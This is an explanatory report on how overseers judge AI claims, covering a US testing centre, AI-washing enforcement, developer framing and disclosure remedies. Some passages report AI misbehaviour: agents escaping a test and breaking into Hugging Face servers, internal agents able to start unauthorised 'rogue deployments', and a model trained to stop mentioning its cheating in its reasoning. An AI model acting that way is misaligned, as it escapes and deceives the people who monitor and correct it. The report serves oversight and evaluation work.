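The Biden administration created a small institute in the Commerce Department to test AI models. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. By May 2026 the institute had carried out 40 pre-release evaluations of models. That month it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but it removed the details from its website within days. Spy agencies and the Commerce Department were then disputing who should control such testing, and the June order gave the leading role to the NSA.

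The centre has since lost much of its independence. In June a brief report, *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026), said the White House had told the centre to stop publishing evaluations. By August members of Congress were asking why publication had stopped. In October *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

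ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader. One director had lasted days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Critics fear that officials close to the president will soften or bury findings that the industry dislikes. Others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. Both could happen. Reporting directly to the White House shortens the feedback delay, which is useful when a decision has to be made in days. But the White House also wants American AI companies to win a race, and without published reports, nobody else can notice if the centre's findings become too reassuring. The White House could keep the speed and avoid that risk by having the centre report to Congress at the same time.

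### A late correction, or a reaction to a company's claims?

The response to Mythos could mean that officials had underestimated AI and were catching up, or that they had taken a developer's word for something they hadn't checked.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, called the announcement successful publicity and complained that reporters had repeated Anthropic's talking points uncritically. He noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced some of Mythos's findings with older, cheaper models that anyone could use. Anthropic also had much to gain from a reputation for the most powerful model, and it chose which examples to describe. For many other flaws it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint. Once a flaw has been repaired and described, Anthropic can use the hash to prove that it knew of the flaw in April, but until then outsiders cannot judge from the hash how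 serious the flaw is.

Aisle's result is awkward for Anthropic, but it doesn't vindicate the officials. If older public models could already find such flaws, the danger had arrived earlier and overseers had been underestimating AI for longer than they realised. Schneier also accepted that finding a flaw is different from turning it into a working attack, and Mythos seems to have been new in its ability to do the second. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model and judged it broadly comparable to its peers on single tasks but better at linking steps into a complete intrusion. It was the first model to complete a simulated attack from start to finish, according to The Next Web, which relied on another website's account of the results.

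Later events also support the view that officials had underestimated AI. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, though this is Anthropic's own count. The stronger evidence comes from a competitor, OpenAI, whose agents escaped from a test in July and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research reconstructed the attack and found that about 700 agents had taken part. Nobody could have cited the attack in April, but it makes it very hard to argue that Anthropic had invented the danger.

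Overseers differed in how well they could check Anthropic's account of the model. Britain had its own test result. Some American authorities were believed to have access to the model, and Bessent could ask banks that were using it. Most European supervisors had only the company's account, and they would have been just as alarmed if it had been exaggerated. Their new belief was roughly correct, but they had no way to check it. All the overseers, including the British, learned of the danger when Anthropic decided to tell them. A less forthcoming developer could have kept such a model secret for months.

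### Bailey's question

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, asked during the spring meetings when it was best to set rules for a technology like this. He said that rules set too early may miss their target or distort how the technology develops, and that if they come too late "things can get out of control".

The EU's 2021 proposal is an example of the first mistake, since it sorted AI by intended purpose shortly before general-purpose models became dominant. The directive of 12 June 2026 looks more like the second. In May, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without an orderly process, the White House would improvise under pressure and probably overreach. The June order came too late to prevent this, because its framework was not due until August.

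Overseers can avoid part of the difficulty by separating measuring from restricting. Bailey's objections to moving early apply to restrictions. A test programme distorts the technology very little, and if the tests turn out to measure the wrong thing, officials can change them much faster than they can change a law. Britain set up its taskforce in 2023 without knowing what it would find. As a result, it had an independent view of Mythos three years later, while its European neighbours were still asking for access.

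Measurement requires developers to give up some time and secrecy, and a country without leading AI companies may have little to offer them in return. Measurement also doesn't settle which results should lead to action. An overseer can at least decide that before the results arrive, without pressure from a company waiting to launch or a bank asking whether it is safe.

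## Spotting inflated claims about AI

Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos turned out to be roughly right, but many other companies have made false claims about their AI, and an overseer who believes them will overestimate it. *AI washing* means making false or inflated claims about whether a product or company uses AI, or about what its AI can do. The term comes from "greenwashing", which means exaggerating a product's environmental benefits, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026).

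Some companies that claim to use AI have none, or secretly pay people to do the work they credit to it. Others have AI but make up its results. In other cases, the AI does well in tests but badly once customers use it, sometimes without anyone having lied. A buyer has to look for different evidence in each case. Payroll records, for example, can expose hidden workers but don't help check an accuracy figure.

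### No AI, or people doing its work

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, with two investment advisers. The SEC (2024) found that Delphia, a Toronto firm, had claimed for years to feed its clients' data to an AI that could predict "which companies and trends are about to make it big", though it had no such AI. It also found that Global Predictions, of San Francisco, had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

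Presto Automation sold restaurants a system for taking drive-through orders. It told investors that the system eliminated human order taking and completed at least 95% of orders without intervention. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the first version of Presto's own technology turned the customer's speech into text, and for every order a worker in a country such as the Philippines or India read the text and entered the order. A more advanced version, which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, still needed a person to enter about 70% of orders.

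Presto's 95% figure measured how often the restaurant's own staff did not have to step in, ignoring interventions by workers abroad. Several executives saw the problem, and one objected in January 2023 that Presto was giving investors the figure "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". A stock analyst who covered the company had assumed that "non-intervention" meant no intervention by anybody, and learned otherwise from a filing that November.

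At its largest customer, Presto used another company's technology and passed on that supplier's figures without checking them. Presto didn't know in detail how much human help the system needed, so its customers and investors couldn't have learned this from Presto. The SEC ordered Presto to stop breaking the law but imposed no fine after considering its finances and cooperation.

The case over Nate, a shopping app, is more extreme. Its founder, Albert Saniger, allegedly raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed purchases on shopping websites "without human intervention". The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that the automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre made the purchases by hand. According to Nisli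 (2026), Nate failed to raise more money after a news report on the matter in June 2022, and it dissolved in January 2023. Saniger has pleaded not guilty. Quinn Emanuel calls this the first AI-disclosure case to head for trial instead of a settlement, so a court may have to decide how much exaggeration amounts to fraud.

If the allegations are true, investors could not have learned the app's real automation rate by trying it, because Nate prioritized their orders so they would go smoothly. An internal dashboard showed the rate, but Saniger restricted access to it and called the data a trade secret. An investor who insisted on seeing the dashboard would have either learned the rate or been refused, and a refusal would itself have been a warning.

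Using people to support an AI is often sensible, but the buyer needs to know about them because the cost, speed and privacy of the service depend on them, and the AI can do less alone than the service can.

### Invented results and missing tests

Kubient, an advertising technology company, sold software called KAI that was supposed to detect fake ad views. In its share offering, Kubient said that KAI had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data and had prevented about 300% more fraud than competing products. According to Quinn Emanuel, the SEC alleged that KAI had analysed no actual data. Kubient's former chief executive pleaded guilty in a related criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

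A company can also mislead buyers by advertising a capability it never tested. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a chatbot it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, charged that DoNotPay had not tested whether the chatbot performed like a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check its legal features. The final order, approved in January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. The chatbot may have been quite good at some legal tasks, but neither DoNotPay nor its customers knew whether it was.

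### Good in tests, poor in use

Workado advertised that its tool could tell AI-written text from human writing with 98% accuracy. Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* (2025) reported that independent testing found it was right 53% of the time on general-purpose content. Both figures may have had some basis, since the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing, while Workado sold the tool for checking all sorts of text. A buyer who asked how accurate the tool was would have been told 98%, so it would have been better to ask what kinds of text Workado had tested it on.

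The FTC's final order bars Workado from making accuracy claims without competent and reliable evidence. Workado paid no fine, according to the law firm Benesch, but it must keep the test data and analysis behind its claims, according to another law firm, Fisher Phillips. Any buyer can ask a seller for the same kind of material.

### What enforcement can tell a buyer

The most prominent cases of 2026 were mainly about money. In April, US prosecutors charged two former executives of iLearningEngines, which sold AI-driven business automation, with fabricating "virtually all" of its customer relationships and revenue (Carrier Management, 2026). In August, GenesisAI and its founder settled charges over a marketplace for AI products that had attracted more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 investors. The SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) alleges that the company's revenue forecasts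 of up to $250 million had no reasonable basis and that its customer waitlist did not exist.

Two FTC settlements that year involved business opportunities. According to the trade site Everything-PR, Growth Cave's scheme cost consumers nearly $50 million, and its supposed "AI software" was one of several false claims. The FTC alleged that Air AI misled small businesses about how well its services performed and how much the businesses could earn. Invented customers are a good reason to distrust a seller's other claims, but a product may not work even if its customers are real.

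Penalties for inflated AI claims are often small, so buyers can't count on them to keep sellers honest. GenesisAI's founder agreed to pay about $109,000 in all, or 2% of what the company had raised. Air AI's operators have to pay $50,000 of an $18 million judgment because they can't afford the rest.

The number of cases also doesn't show how common AI washing is. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) reports that the FTC began more than a dozen cases associated with AI washing in 2025, while the law firm DLA Piper (2026) counts only three AI-related deceptive marketing cases filed between April 2025 and February 2026. They are presumably counting different things. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the SEC's actions of all kinds fell to 348 in the year to September 2026. Yet shareholders' class actions over AI had risen from a handful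 a year to more than a dozen, according to Secretariat's *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (2026). In October the SEC's enforcement director said the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures, according to *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* (Prentice, 2026). For now, the lack of charges against a seller is very weak evidence that its claims are true.

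### How an overestimate becomes a bad decision

Removing a human check is especially risky when the AI's apparent performance depends partly on that check. The invented bank supervisor relied on two banks' figures for missed cases when it let banks cut the staff who recheck the results of software that detects money laundering. If those figures credited the software with cases that the checkers had caught, the software alone missed more cases than the figures showed, and the banks would find out only after the checkers had left. Presto's executives understood how much human checks can improve accuracy. In January 2022 one of them wrote that it "can even get to 95% or more with humans".

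In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, and said that a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that its assessment had been wrong and let the staff keep their jobs. The bot may well have answered some calls by itself, but the bank was wrong to conclude that it no longer needed the 45 people, and its overtime bill was a reason to doubt that conclusion.

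The school district in Utica, New York, spent about $3.7 million on Evolv scanners that could not do what the company claimed, which was to use AI to pick out weapons while ignoring harmless items. In October 2022 a student got a seven-inch knife past a scanner and stabbed another student. According to the FTC's later complaint against Evolv, officials then made the scanners more sensitive, which led to a 50% false alarm rate. So the district could catch more knives only by searching many more students who had none, and the extra searches used up much of the time and labour the scanners were supposed to save.

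Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Everything-PR reports that the order bars unsupported claims about weapons detection, false alarms and screening speed, and gave certain school customers 60 days to cancel their contracts. Before signing, a district could protect itself more cheaply by having staff carry various knives through a scanner, along with the laptops and water bottles that pupils bring to school.

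### When users and executives mislead themselves

People can overestimate an AI even when no seller has deceived them. Fleischaker reports that the US advertising industry's review body often finds productivity claims based on users' impressions instead of measurements. A trial by METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, shows how wrong such impressions can be.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks on large software projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had reduced their time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions and spent some of their time reviewing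 and correcting its work.

The 19% slowdown is out of date as a measure of what AI does for programmers. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR thinks they probably understate the time saved, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. The models have also improved greatly since then. Anyone who cites the 2025 result today as proof that AI slows programmers down is underestimating how much it helps, the opposite of the mistake the programmers in the first trial made.

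The finding about self-assessment should hold for longer, because it concerns people more than any particular model. But a trial with 16 participants can't establish how large the error usually is. When staff say they "feel much more productive" with an AI tool, a director can conclude that they like it, but not that they get more done.

Company surveys also find a gap between hopes and results. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and that share had stopped growing. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% of their firms had seen no effect on employment or productivity in the previous three years, but the executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the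 next three. They used AI for about an hour and a half a week on average, and a quarter didn't use it at all, so many were judging it mostly by what others had told them.

The surveys are better evidence that most companies had little measured benefit from AI by 2026 than that these executives overestimate it. Better tools take time to affect profits, and competition may force companies to pass the savings on to customers. The share of companies that report some effect can also stay flat while the effect grows at the companies that have one. Given how fast AI is improving, a forecast of 1.4% over three years could easily turn out to be too low. Still, a board has reason to ask what its own company has measured.

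### Questions that test a claim

The questions in the table apply to a seller's claims and, in slightly different form, to the claim that AI can't do something.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | The same question about a dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of the work do people do? | Logs showing how many cases nobody touched, including contractors; bills from outsourcing firms | Does "it still needs a human" mean for every case or for one in fifty? |
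| What does the figure count, and who measured it? | The definition of a success, the raw results, and who paid for the test | Who ran the test that the AI failed, and did they give it suitable tools and instructions? |
| Which cases did the test cover? | A trial on a random sample of the buyer's own cases, which the seller has not seen | Did the AI fail at ordinary work or at a puzzle chosen to defeat it? |
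| What is the comparison? | The same cases done by present staff or the present tool, with time spent on corrections included | How often do people make the same mistake? |
| Can we use it now? | A version that the buyer can run without the seller in the room | Which model failed, when, and has anyone tried a newer one? |

A small trial can expose a badly wrong claim. Suppose a school tests Workado's tool on 20 texts whose authors it knows. A tool that is right 98% of the time would get at least 18 right in about 99 out of 100 such trials, while one that is right 53% of the time would do so in about 1 out of 2,000.

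Rare errors take far more test cases to rule out than common ones. An AI with an error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without a mistake, so a perfect result on 300 cases only just supports the claim that its error rate is below 1%. An insurer that can't tolerate one bad decision in a thousand would need about 3,000 cases without a mistake, and should probably keep its human checkers while it collects them.

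Directors can rarely run a trial themselves, but before a staff cut they can ask managers to write down how they expect it to affect errors, complaints and overtime, and which results would make them reverse it. A regulator can order a company to keep its test data. Sellers sometimes have good reasons to withhold records, such as other customers' privacy, but a confidentiality agreement or an inspection at the seller's office will usually address those concerns.

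### Why not discount everything?

Someone who has read about enough of these cases may make a different mistake by discounting every claim about AI. Halving every claim would have been about right for Workado's 98%, far too generous to Nate if the charges are true, and badly wrong about Mythos, whose announcement some people dismissed as publicity. No single discount fits all three because the quality of the evidence behind them varied so much.

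A false claim is also better evidence about the seller than about the technology. If the prosecutors are right, Nate's AI could hardly complete a purchase in 2021. AI agents can now shop online, so anyone who concluded from Nate's case that AI couldn't would have been right for a few years at most.

In a trial by the Congressional Research Service, fewer than 3% of AI-written bill summaries met the service's standards. That result deserves the same questions as a seller's success story. A member of Congress could ask which model the service used, what instructions it gave, and whether it has repeated the trial with a newer model. The member could also ask how many unedited first drafts by the service's own staff would meet those standards.

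## Judging information that comes from the developer

The hypothetical bank supervisor is 75% sure that developers' safeguards would keep criminals from using a dangerous model, and its only source is a developer's presentation. That belief could be wrong even if everything in the presentation is true, because the developer chose what to show and knows far more about its models than the supervisor does. Economists call this difference in knowledge an *information asymmetry*. *Developer framing* is the developer's choice of which tests, comparisons, risks and definitions an overseer sees. Investigators caught Presto by looking for false statements, but that method does not detect developer framing.

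### What a developer knows that its overseers don't

Developers have models that nobody outside the company can use. Some are newer than anything on sale. Others are "helpful-only" versions of existing products, which comply with any request. The company's researchers use these in their work. Someone who asks the public product for help with a break-in and gets a refusal learns nothing about whether the model could have helped.

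*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why a regulator may not know to ask about a model that a developer uses only internally. Once a model is on sale, users, researchers, journalists and competitors produce information about it, whether or not the developer wants them to, but they produce none about a model used only inside the company.

Outsiders also know little about how developers use their own AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said that AI writes about 90% of the company's code, but that figure doesn't show how much of the code a person reviews or how long the AI works without supervision. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers disclose both, along with the share of their computing that goes to internal models. Anthropic has voluntarily reported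 that its staff used Mythos widely before the announcement, and that the model made them four times as productive on average. An overseer should ask how Anthropic measured that gain, because the programmers in METR's trial badly misjudged their own speed.

An overseer would also want to hear about failed tests and training incidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers know what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed on internal evaluations, and that much of this never becomes public. A "failed test" may mean that the model showed a dangerous ability, that a safeguard failed, or that the test itself didn't work. Broken tests are worth reporting too, since a developer may be quicker to find fault with a test whose result it dislikes.

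But developers don't know everything about their own systems. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues. A government may also know more than any developer about what foreign hackers are trying to do. So some exchanges of information would help both sides.

### How framing works in each channel

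In a *system card*, or model card, a developer describes a model, its tests and its safeguards. xAI (2025) wrote in its card for Grok 4 that the model, with safeguards in place, presented a low risk of malicious use and loss of control. The company chose the tests, ran them and decided what counted as low. xAI may have been right, but an analyst should record "low" as the company's opinion and list the test results separately.

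A developer's definition of a "frontier model" can determine whether it publishes a safety report at all. Fortune reported that OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 in 2025 because the model was "not a frontier model", since the company's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. OpenAI was meanwhile advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. These comparisons can both be correct, because OpenAI used stronger models as the reference when explaining the missing report and a weaker one when selling the product.

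A missing model card is harder to interpret. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, despite promising at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose what its models could do and how it assessed their risks. Google replied that it had tested the model before release, and it published a card later. The delay therefore did not prove that the results were bad, but anyone who had to make a decision before the card appeared had only Google's assurance.

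Launch announcements frame a model mainly through the *baseline*, which is whatever the developer compares it with. The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026) examined a chart that Google published in October 2026 with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The chart compared Argon with three rival models, and Argon scored highest on 13 of 19 rows, tied on one and trailed on five. Argon also came first on an outside ranking, the Vals Index, but the model in second place, 1.9 points behind, was missing from Google's chart. The Stochastic Parrot is an automated site, so its counts need checking, which anyone can do against the chart.

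In a safety framework, a developer sets out which dangers it will test for and how it will respond, and this choice influences which risks readers consider. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covered weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, and treated misalignment only in an exploratory way. Google had chosen the first four as the most likely sources of severe harm. That is a reasonable criterion, but a ministry worried about wrongly refused welfare benefits would find nothing about them on the list. The list also changes over time, and eleven months later Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had a long chapter on loss of control.

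The Argon report finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and next that some components of that research are being automated while people remain involved. An official who remembers only the first finding, and forgets the words "end-to-end", will misjudge how fast AI is changing.

Officials learn more from private previews because they can choose some of the tests themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI let the British and American testing institutes examine unreleased versions of classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. According to Charnock and colleagues, government testers found several ways past them, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. But the developers still decided what to share and when, and an institute that depends on their invitations has a reason to soften its public criticism of them.

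### What one clean result is worth

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability. A test detects the ability 60% of the time when it is present and never gives a false alarm. Imagine 1,000 such models, of which 200 have the ability and 800 don't.

If the developer and the overseer agree on one test in advance, all 800 harmless models pass it. So do 40% of the dangerous ones, or 80 models. Of the 880 models with a clean result, 80 are dangerous:

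80 / (80 + 800) = 9.1%

Now suppose the developer runs three independent tests and shows the overseer only a clean one. A dangerous model leaves the developer with nothing clean to show only if all three tests detect the ability, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. The other 78.4% of dangerous models, or 156.8 out of 200, produce at least one clean result:

156.8 / (156.8 + 800) = 16.4%

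The overseer sees the same document in both cases. If the overseer assumes this was the only test, it will put the chance at 9.1% when it should put it at 16.4%. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of tests and shows what the overseer could conclude if the developer showed every result and all were clean.

| Tests run | Chance of the ability after one clean result that the developer picked | Chance after seeing every result, all clean |
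|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 13.8% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 16.4% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 18.7% | 0.3% |

An overseer learns more from extra tests if it sees all the results, but if the developer reports only a favourable one, extra tests make that result less informative. If the developer runs ten tests and picks one clean result to report, the chance that the model is dangerous is still 19.9%, so the overseer learns almost nothing from it. An overseer usually doesn't know how many tests the developer ran. If it thinks one test and three tests are equally likely, whether or not the model is dangerous, then after seeing a clean result it should put the chance that the model is dangerous at about 12.9%.

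A developer can give overseers skewed evidence without being dishonest. A team may get an alarming result, suspect a fault in the test, improve the test and publish the new result. If the team would not have looked for a fault after a reassuring result, this skews the evidence much as deliberate selection would.

Real tests are rarely independent. Three tests that use the same poor tools, or that the model recognises as tests, will tend to miss the same ability. Hiding results then does less damage, but extra clean results are also less reassuring. If the three tests always agreed, they would amount to one test, and every figure in the table would be 9.1%.

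Developers have reason to pick their highest scores for launch charts. A model that is excellent at finding bugs in software is probably also useful to someone who wants to exploit them, so a big difference between the coding ability in an advertisement and the hacking ability in a system card is worth asking about.

### Lobbying and regulatory capture

According to *Law Proofing the Future*, policymakers who know they are ignorant turn to experts, but in AI those experts often work for companies with an interest in the answer. Governments can borrow company staff, set up advisory councils or let firms try products under supervision, but Mila, a Canadian AI institute, points out that each option has problems. Borrowed staff, for instance, may expect to return to the industry.

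*Regulatory capture* is the worst outcome of such dependence. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, a bad rule that officials devised on their own is not capture, and neither is a good rule that a company suggested.

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024 to find out how AI companies exert influence in the United States. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, funders and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, some of them in Britain and the EU. They did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed people a table of possible methods of influence, invited them to add others, and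 asked which mattered most.

| Method of influence | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (steering which problems policymakers discuss) | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Managing the information that policymakers receive | 9 |
| The status that policymakers accord to the industry | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

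Interviewees mentioned agenda-setting more often than managing information. If they are right, developers would keep much of their influence even if they had to publish more test results, because an official can have accurate answers to questions that a company chose.

These counts don't measure how often each method succeeds. The prepared table may have prompted some answers, and people at the companies might have described the same meetings differently. Interviews were still a sensible choice, since most lobbying leaves little public trace. Most interviewees did not think the industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence it had.

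They mostly feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none, whereas the older theory of capture predicts that big companies will seek strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* also doubts the older theory here, because technology companies have seldom lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. An overseer should be ready for both, and can tell them apart by reading the amendments a company proposes and working out who would have to do less, or more, if they passed.

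### Are developers telling the public more?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, from training data to the effects of their products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

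Part of the fall comes from changes to the index, which added new indicators and some secretive companies. But most companies scored in both years also did worse, with Meta down 29 points and OpenAI down 14. Some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before, including AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, which had revealed its training compute in 2024.

The scores partly reflect how much effort companies put into reporting. Companies that prepared their own reports for the index did considerably better than those, including Anthropic, whose information the researchers had to collect. The index also counts only public information, so a company that tells a government testing institute a great deal could still score badly.

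For an overseer concerned with dangerous abilities, the details are more useful than the totals. IBM's total of 95 is evidence that it tells the public a lot, but not that its models are safe. Companies tended to publish many test results but said too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. Only some let outsiders test a model before release. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers can't tell whether the answers were in that data. A complete set of documents can also describe poor tests, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) warns that developers may present completeness as if it were rigour.

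### When developers report bad news

Developers sometimes publish findings that embarrass them. Many AI models write out their reasoning before answering, and safety staff read this text for signs of cheating. In October 2026 Google disclosed that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to a model's written reasoning. Such a penalty can teach the model to stop mentioning shortcuts rather than stop taking them.

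Google estimated the effect of the penalty on reasoning from a small training run that was not part of any product (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention it less. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have believed that cheating was falling sharply while it was increasing.

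Dragan and Popa (2026) told the public about this in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on the day of Argon's launch. The disclosure carried fairly little risk for Google, though, because it concerned a small run and supported the company's stated policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning. It shows that a developer will report some bad news, and other developers can learn from it, but nobody outside Google can say how much other bad news there was.

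Developers have also issued much stronger warnings. They often know the most about the subject, and overseers learned about Mythos only because Anthropic told them. There are three main views on why companies give such warnings.

In a BBC article excerpted in Information for Practice's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, technology leaders reply to critics that they are warning people about an inevitable future and that safety is a priority. Anthropic's decision not to put Mythos on general sale supports the view that these warnings are sincere, because the company gave up revenue, at least for a while.

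Others see AI companies' warnings as marketing. The linguist Emily Bender called them part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Montreal AI Ethics Institute compares them with "fear, uncertainty and doubt", a phrase that the engineer Gene Amdahl used in the 1970s to condemn IBM's sales tactics. The comparison is imperfect, because IBM's salespeople made customers nervous about competitors' machines, not IBM's own. But Fortune (2026) argues that Amodei's warnings worked on engineers, safety researchers, business customers and investors, and the last two groups have money to spend. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport, a computer scientist, writes that companies could build useful AI products without any fear of causing catastrophe, and calls their "doom trolling" a choice.

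The third view is that developers issue the warnings to influence regulation. Critics in the BBC article say that talk of apocalypse distracts people from harm that AI is already doing and encourages the idea that regulators should stand aside. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, worries that the warnings will instead lead to restrictions. It argues that lawmakers who know little about a new technology adopt the account of the problem they hear most often, and if that account is all about danger, they write rules that large companies can bend in their favour.

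A warning can be sincere, good for sales and useful in a negotiation, and none of this determines whether it is true. Bender's objection is the most useful to an overseer because it concerns evidence. It applies fully to a company that announces a frightening model and lets nobody examine it, but much less to the Mythos warning, because British officials tested the model themselves. Newport's claim has also become harder to defend since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

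An overseer can ask whether a chief executive's warning is specific enough for others to check, rather than guess what the executive really thinks. It can also compare the company's public statements with what it asks of lawmakers. A company that warns of catastrophe and accepts burdensome duties deserves more trust than one that gives the same warning while trying to remove those duties from a bill.

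### What each remedy can reveal

Overseers have four main ways to learn what a developer would otherwise keep to itself.

| Remedy | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests fixed in advance | Results that the developer would have dropped | Abilities that nobody thought to test for |
| Independent access | What internal models can do, how staff use them, and weaknesses the developer overlooked | Whatever the developer withholds or redacts |
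| Duty to report incidents | Serious events, including some inside the company | Problems that the developer didn't notice or that fall outside the legal definition |
| Whistleblower protection | Things that managers know and have decided not to report | Things that no protected employee knows |

Registering tests in advance addresses the selection problem in the calculation. Kwon and Casper point out that drug companies must give the US Food and Drug Administration detailed plans of their trials before they start, so officials know which results to expect. If an AI developer had to register all three tests in the example, three clean results would bring the chance down to 1.6%, and a missing result would be easy to notice. The registration also has to specify the model version and tools, or the developer could keep changing the setup until the model passed.

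Independent access can reveal more because outsiders choose what to look for. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

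The companies could not veto METR's report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements, but they could remove confidential details about themselves. METR also admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Any company could have withdrawn without METR telling anyone. Readers therefore know which companies finished the exercise but not whether others started it, so the selection problem applies to companies as well as to tests.

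California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies mostly on disclosure. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), certain developers of frontier models must publish a safety framework, post a report before offering a new model to others, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes an earlier version of the bill that would also have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them.

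Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips. From 2027, California's emergency office will publish an anonymised summary each year. This is useful feedback for the state, but a bank supervisor elsewhere may wait a year to read about an incident and still not know which developer was involved. A training error like Google's would probably not count as a critical incident, since it harmed nobody.

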